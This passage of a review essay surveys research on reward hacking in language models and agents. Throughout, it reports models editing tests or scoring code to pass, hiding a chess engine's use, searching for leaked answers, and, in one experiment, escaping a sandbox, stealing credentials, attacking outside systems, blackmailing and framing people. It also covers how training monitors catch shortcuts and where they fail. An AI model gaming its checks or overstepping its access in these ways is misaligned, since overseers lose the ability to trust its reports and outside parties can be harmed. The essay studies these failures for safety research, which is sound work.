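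Some tasks need a lot of optimisation, which makes it hard to stop early. A starting model that gets each step of a 300-step task right 70% of the time will almost never finish. A policy that always finishes must have moved at least d = 10.3 from that model, however good the reward is, and on the example curve, optimising against the reward model does more harm than good by that distance. If the starting model gets each step right 95% of the time, the distance is only 3.9, which is before the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to single replies, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the disagreement depends on how far the policy has to move. Better pretraining shortens the distance for a given task, but developers then attempt longer tasks.

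### What a policy learns from a flawed reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questioned a different step, the assumption that a trained policy will try to maximise its reward. In Turner's account, reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computation produced the last action, not a prize that the policy sees and wants. An agent rewarded for collecting coins may learn to pursue coins, or to move right because the coins were always on the right, without ever forming any idea of reward. Knowing which behaviour would score highest therefore doesn't tell us what the trained policy will try to do.

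Language models give this view some extra support, because their pretraining data contains a great deal about what people want. RL may only have to bring out a disposition to follow people's intentions, and a few wrong rewards might not disturb it. Bad behaviour can also have causes other than bad rewards. When Claude 4 models misbehaved in simulated agent tasks, Anthropic considered whether training had rewarded the behaviour by mistake. It concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining. This suggests that rewards were less responsible for the misbehaviour, but it also means that pretraining habits can't be relied on to fill the gaps.

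Understanding what people intend does not ensure that a model will do it, either. *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (June 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes models that cheated on their tasks even though they could tell that users would not want it. Lawrence Chan, who wrote it with Sydney Von Arx and Beth Barnes, also co-wrote the argument under discussion. According to NIST, the US standards agency, METR's researchers saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. This doesn't refute Turner, since editing tests may be only a habit.

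In a November 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks it could cheat on. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues had found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that explicitly requesting an unwanted behaviour during training makes a model less likely to learn it.

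In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that a correct program would fail and only a cheat could pass. The models that learned to hack eventually did so nearly every time. They also became more willing to blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for a financial violation. Models trained with an inoculation prompt hacked too, but they were about as willing to blackmail or frame someone as models that had never learned to hack. The flawed reward and the hack were the same in both cases, but what else the models learned depended on how the instructions described the hack.

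This is good evidence that developers can tolerate some flaws, but the protection is fragile. Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. But after RL it was more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55, than the models that had received no protection, which scored 0.25 to 0.36. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

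*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger Anthropic experiment that tested what happens when hacking goes unchecked. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its enclosure, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

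In tests without a clear grader, however, the same model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Contrary to what a reader of Turner might have hoped, the flawed reward did produce a flawed aim, but the aim was narrow. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that models with this narrow aim would probably be noticeable at first, and that related aims, such as seeking deployment regardless of reward, carry different risks.

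In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in a model that nobody had deliberately corrupted. They used checkpoints from the RL run behind OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

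| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The left-hand column would be lower than the other if the policy were following the leaders' wishes. It is higher at both stages, and the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run. The researchers saw a similar trend in trivial choices of coding style, where the late checkpoint increasingly followed whatever it believed the grader preferred. The policy's choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders. Training for reward hacking had the same effect on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points, although the documents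 never mentioned the hacks it had learned. The shift rose only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

Højmark and colleagues caution that this is one RL run, mostly on short programming tasks, and that training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. On two of their four main coding evaluations, the evidence for an increase was mixed. The result also doesn't describe OpenAI's released o3, which did have safety training. But it counts against the hope that capable models will ignore the flaws in their rewards. The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite, so how well such a policy behaves depends on how good its grader is.

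## Do rewards fail more as tasks get harder and models more capable?

Ngo and colleagues predict that graders will fall behind as tasks get harder and policies get better at them. Leike expects graders to keep up with help from AI. Some experiments test this by training a policy on a flawed reward and tracking both the proxy and true rewards. Most experiments give a trained model a task with a loophole and count how often the model uses it. Those counts show what habits the model learned in training, but rarely which rewards caused them.

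### Harder tasks

Researchers usually measure cheating by reading transcripts and judging what the model was doing. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by planting the loopholes themselves. They gave language models text games and a folder that contained the game's code, which had a bug, and a hidden file with the answer. Software recorded every time a model opened the answer file or exploited the bug. Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, ten times per level. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

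Some of this may happen because harder games can take longer. A Tower of Hanoi with more disks takes more moves, which gives a model more time to come across the files. But the harder Wordle games allowed fewer guesses, so longer games can't explain an increase there. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but didn't eliminate them. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under that kind of pressure. The difficulty of winning honestly seems to be a bigger reason for hacking than high stakes.

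*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared standard and hard versions of the same computing tasks, such as finding particular records in a large log. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but allowed the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. The table shows results for five of them.

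| Model | Tasks completed | Cheated on standard versions | Cheated on hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The smallest increases mean little on their own, but chance is very unlikely to produce an increase in all 13 models. We would expect this from comparing the expected rewards of faking and honest work, because a harder task lowers the chance that honest work succeeds and changes the chance of getting away with a fake much less. When Thaman also strung tasks together into chains, cheating rose sharply once a chain reached its fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see. Thaman's explanation is that models are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't check their own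 work.

All of these models had finished training. Rogero's review quotes the written reasoning of an OpenAI model during training. The review is a useful guide to the primary papers, though it comes from an organisation with a firm position on the danger. After the model's program had repeatedly run out of time, the model looked for the "simplest hack" and decided to use it. One excerpt can't show how often this happens, but the order of events fits Thaman's account.

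### More capable models

The claim that more capable agents exploit flaws in their rewards more goes back to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They kept each proxy fixed and increased the agents' capability, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. For five of the nine proxies the true reward fell, and for four of those it fell suddenly once the agents passed some level of capability.

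In one of the sudden cases, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so traffic on the motorway didn't have to brake, but the stopped cars did not complete their journeys. A developer who tested only the small networks would not have seen this failure coming.

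In the other four cases the flaw did no such harm. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and usually scored more points in the real game. More skill hurts only when it makes possible behaviour that the proxy and the true reward rank differently. Pan and colleagues also never repaired a proxy as the agents improved, whereas developers of language models do.

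Thaman's benchmark allows a comparison closer to current practice, and in it, how a model was trained predicts cheating better than how capable it is. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, V3 learned mostly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned by RL. On the standard tasks, V3 cheated in 0.6% of its scored attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with roughly 275 attempts each. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of RL. But ability alone doesn't explain the difference, since R1-Zero completed only slightly more tasks than V3. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks of any model and never cheated on the standard versions, while o3 completed almost as many and cheated often.

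Two other benchmarks had opposite results on whether rewards fail more as models become more capable. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. Models were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 54% of the impossible tasks in one set based on real software projects and 76% in another, but only 2.9% in one set of simpler, single-file problems. More capable models generally cheated more on the software projects, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

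*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found less reward hacking in stronger models. Agents built 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature separately, but not a second set of tests that used the features together. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was larger for weaker models.

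The benchmarks give different results largely because only SpecBench rewards skill at doing the task honestly. The tasks in ImpossibleBench can't be done honestly, so extra skill can only help a model get past the tests, and a weak model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. In SpecBench, skill also helps a model write a program that works, and a weak model whose features don't work together gets a large gap even if it never tried to cheat. Some agents clearly did try, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs. But because the SpecBench gap mixes cheating with ordinary bad programming, we can't tell from it how much of the improvement is greater honesty.

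ImpossibleBench fixes p, the chance of honest success, at zero and lets only q, the chance of a successful fake, rise with capability. SpecBench lets both rise. Its results suggest that p can outweigh q on tasks within a model's reach, but that this reach is limited, because the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs also had difficult interactions between features.

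Cheating in ImpossibleBench also depended heavily on the instructions. On one set of the simpler problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the software projects, letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. A strong model that can cheat will not necessarily do so when it has an acceptable way to fail.

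### When passing the tests isn't solving the problem

Grading should be most reliable in coding, because a computer can run the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team's developers at Alibaba turn past repairs of public software into training tasks. A repair usually includes corrected code and new tests that check it. The developers restore the software to its state before the repair, give the model a description of the problem and hold back the new tests. They confirm that the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The model earns the reward if its version passes the tests.

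The tests may check too little and reward a wrong repair, or require something missing from the description and give a correct repair no reward. The Qwen developers found descriptions that relied on private Slack discussions and tests that required the program to reproduce a typo. Such defects were much more common among tasks their model never solved. Some tasks look hard only because their rewards are wrong, so a developer who selects the hardest tasks for training will include more of these. When the developers filtered out defective tasks, the model improved on two benchmarks and scored about the same on a third.

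The tests also judge only the finished code, not how the model obtained it. The Qwen developers had already removed the leaks they knew about, which helped somewhat. In a sample of training runs, attempts that interfered with the scoring passed only 41% of the time, against 60% overall, so interference no longer gave an advantage. But in about 4% of runs the model searched for an existing solution, and those runs passed 72% of the time, so RL would tend to reinforce the searching.

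So they added a monitor that reads the record of each run and lowers the reward when it finds a suspicious shortcut. As training went on, an AI reviewer searched for new kinds of shortcut, and the developers added them to the monitor's list. They then compared models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. On average, the model trained without it passed 68.8% of tasks, 40.2% cleanly and 28.6% with a shortcut that the monitor flagged. The model trained with it passed 61.1%, nearly all of them cleanly, so it was the better model even though it scored lower on the tests.

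This is the best evidence here that a better grader can improve what a model learns during training. However, the same monitor both trained the model and measured the result, so a shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate pass. This leaves room for the subtler misbehaviour that Ngo and colleagues warn about, a risk that the AI reviewer reduces but does not remove.

Other fixes during training have been simpler. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to confuse an AI judge by putting complicated code in its answers. Adding a style check stopped this in later runs. In web design, the Qwen developers found that a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots encouraged ever longer code, while a judge that clicked through the finished page did not. For finished models, Thaman found that tighter controls on the test environment cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% across the benchmark,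 with almost no loss in tasks completed.

A model may keep trying to cheat even after a loophole is closed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine fully trained models 20 repair tasks from three large software projects. The environment had no internet access and contained no trace of the official repairs. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on harder tasks. No model did so on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui counted as cheating. Gui could not test OpenAI's GPT models because they were incompatible with the software.

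Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. That's plausible, since searching earned them nothing here. But Gui did not observe their training, and an honest programmer might also do some of the things Gui counted, such as listing the libraries on a computer. If Gui is right, models can keep a habit they learned from a bad reward even after the loophole is gone, so developers need to fix the training environment as well as the test.

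The Qwen developers conclude that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as policies become more capable. Their results support updating the grader during training, but don't show whether developers can keep doing so for much stronger models, or for work that no set of tests can check.

### Why the newest models cheat less

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the seven models with the lowest rates, out of 20 tested, all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.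 It gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The test counts cases where an agent fools a scorer, defeats the purpose of its task, or crosses a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using.

These figures show that more capable models don't always cheat more, but not why the leading models cheat so little. Better rewards are one possible reason. The Qwen experiment shows that better rewards can reduce cheating, and Gui's result for Claude is consistent with that explanation. By August, Anthropic's researchers had also identified 80 hackable environments in the company's own training, which they had to do before they could repair them. But Gray Swan tested the models, not the rewards used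 to train them, so its results can't show whether better rewards are the reason.

Developers may instead have trained their models against the kinds of cheating they already knew about. This would make the models cheat less in familiar situations but might do little in new ones. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models are unlikely to have trained on them, but they may have trained on similar ones. Cheating rates do vary between tests. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated far more often in peralice's environments than in Gray Swan's. Roth and colleagues found similar variation within a single benchmark, where GLM-5.1 opened its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of runs but opened the planted answers in only 10%.

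The models may also still misbehave in ways the tests miss. Missed cheating is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Gray Swan caught some other companies' models cheating on the same test more than half the time. For it to do so, the leading models would have to be much better at hiding their cheating or at recognising a test. Fable 5.2 may be recognising tests, since it cheated far less in one of peralice's environments when a single line identified the environment as a benchmark.

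What counts as cheating is also not always clear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five games. Hoang suggests the original instruction was ambiguous. That ambiguity could excuse using the program, but it is a weaker excuse for not disclosing its use.

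An average also does not measure how serious the remaining cases are. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face and four other organisations, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. These models predate those at the top of Gray Swan's list.

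Cheating can also spread between agents, which testing them one at a time may miss. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.
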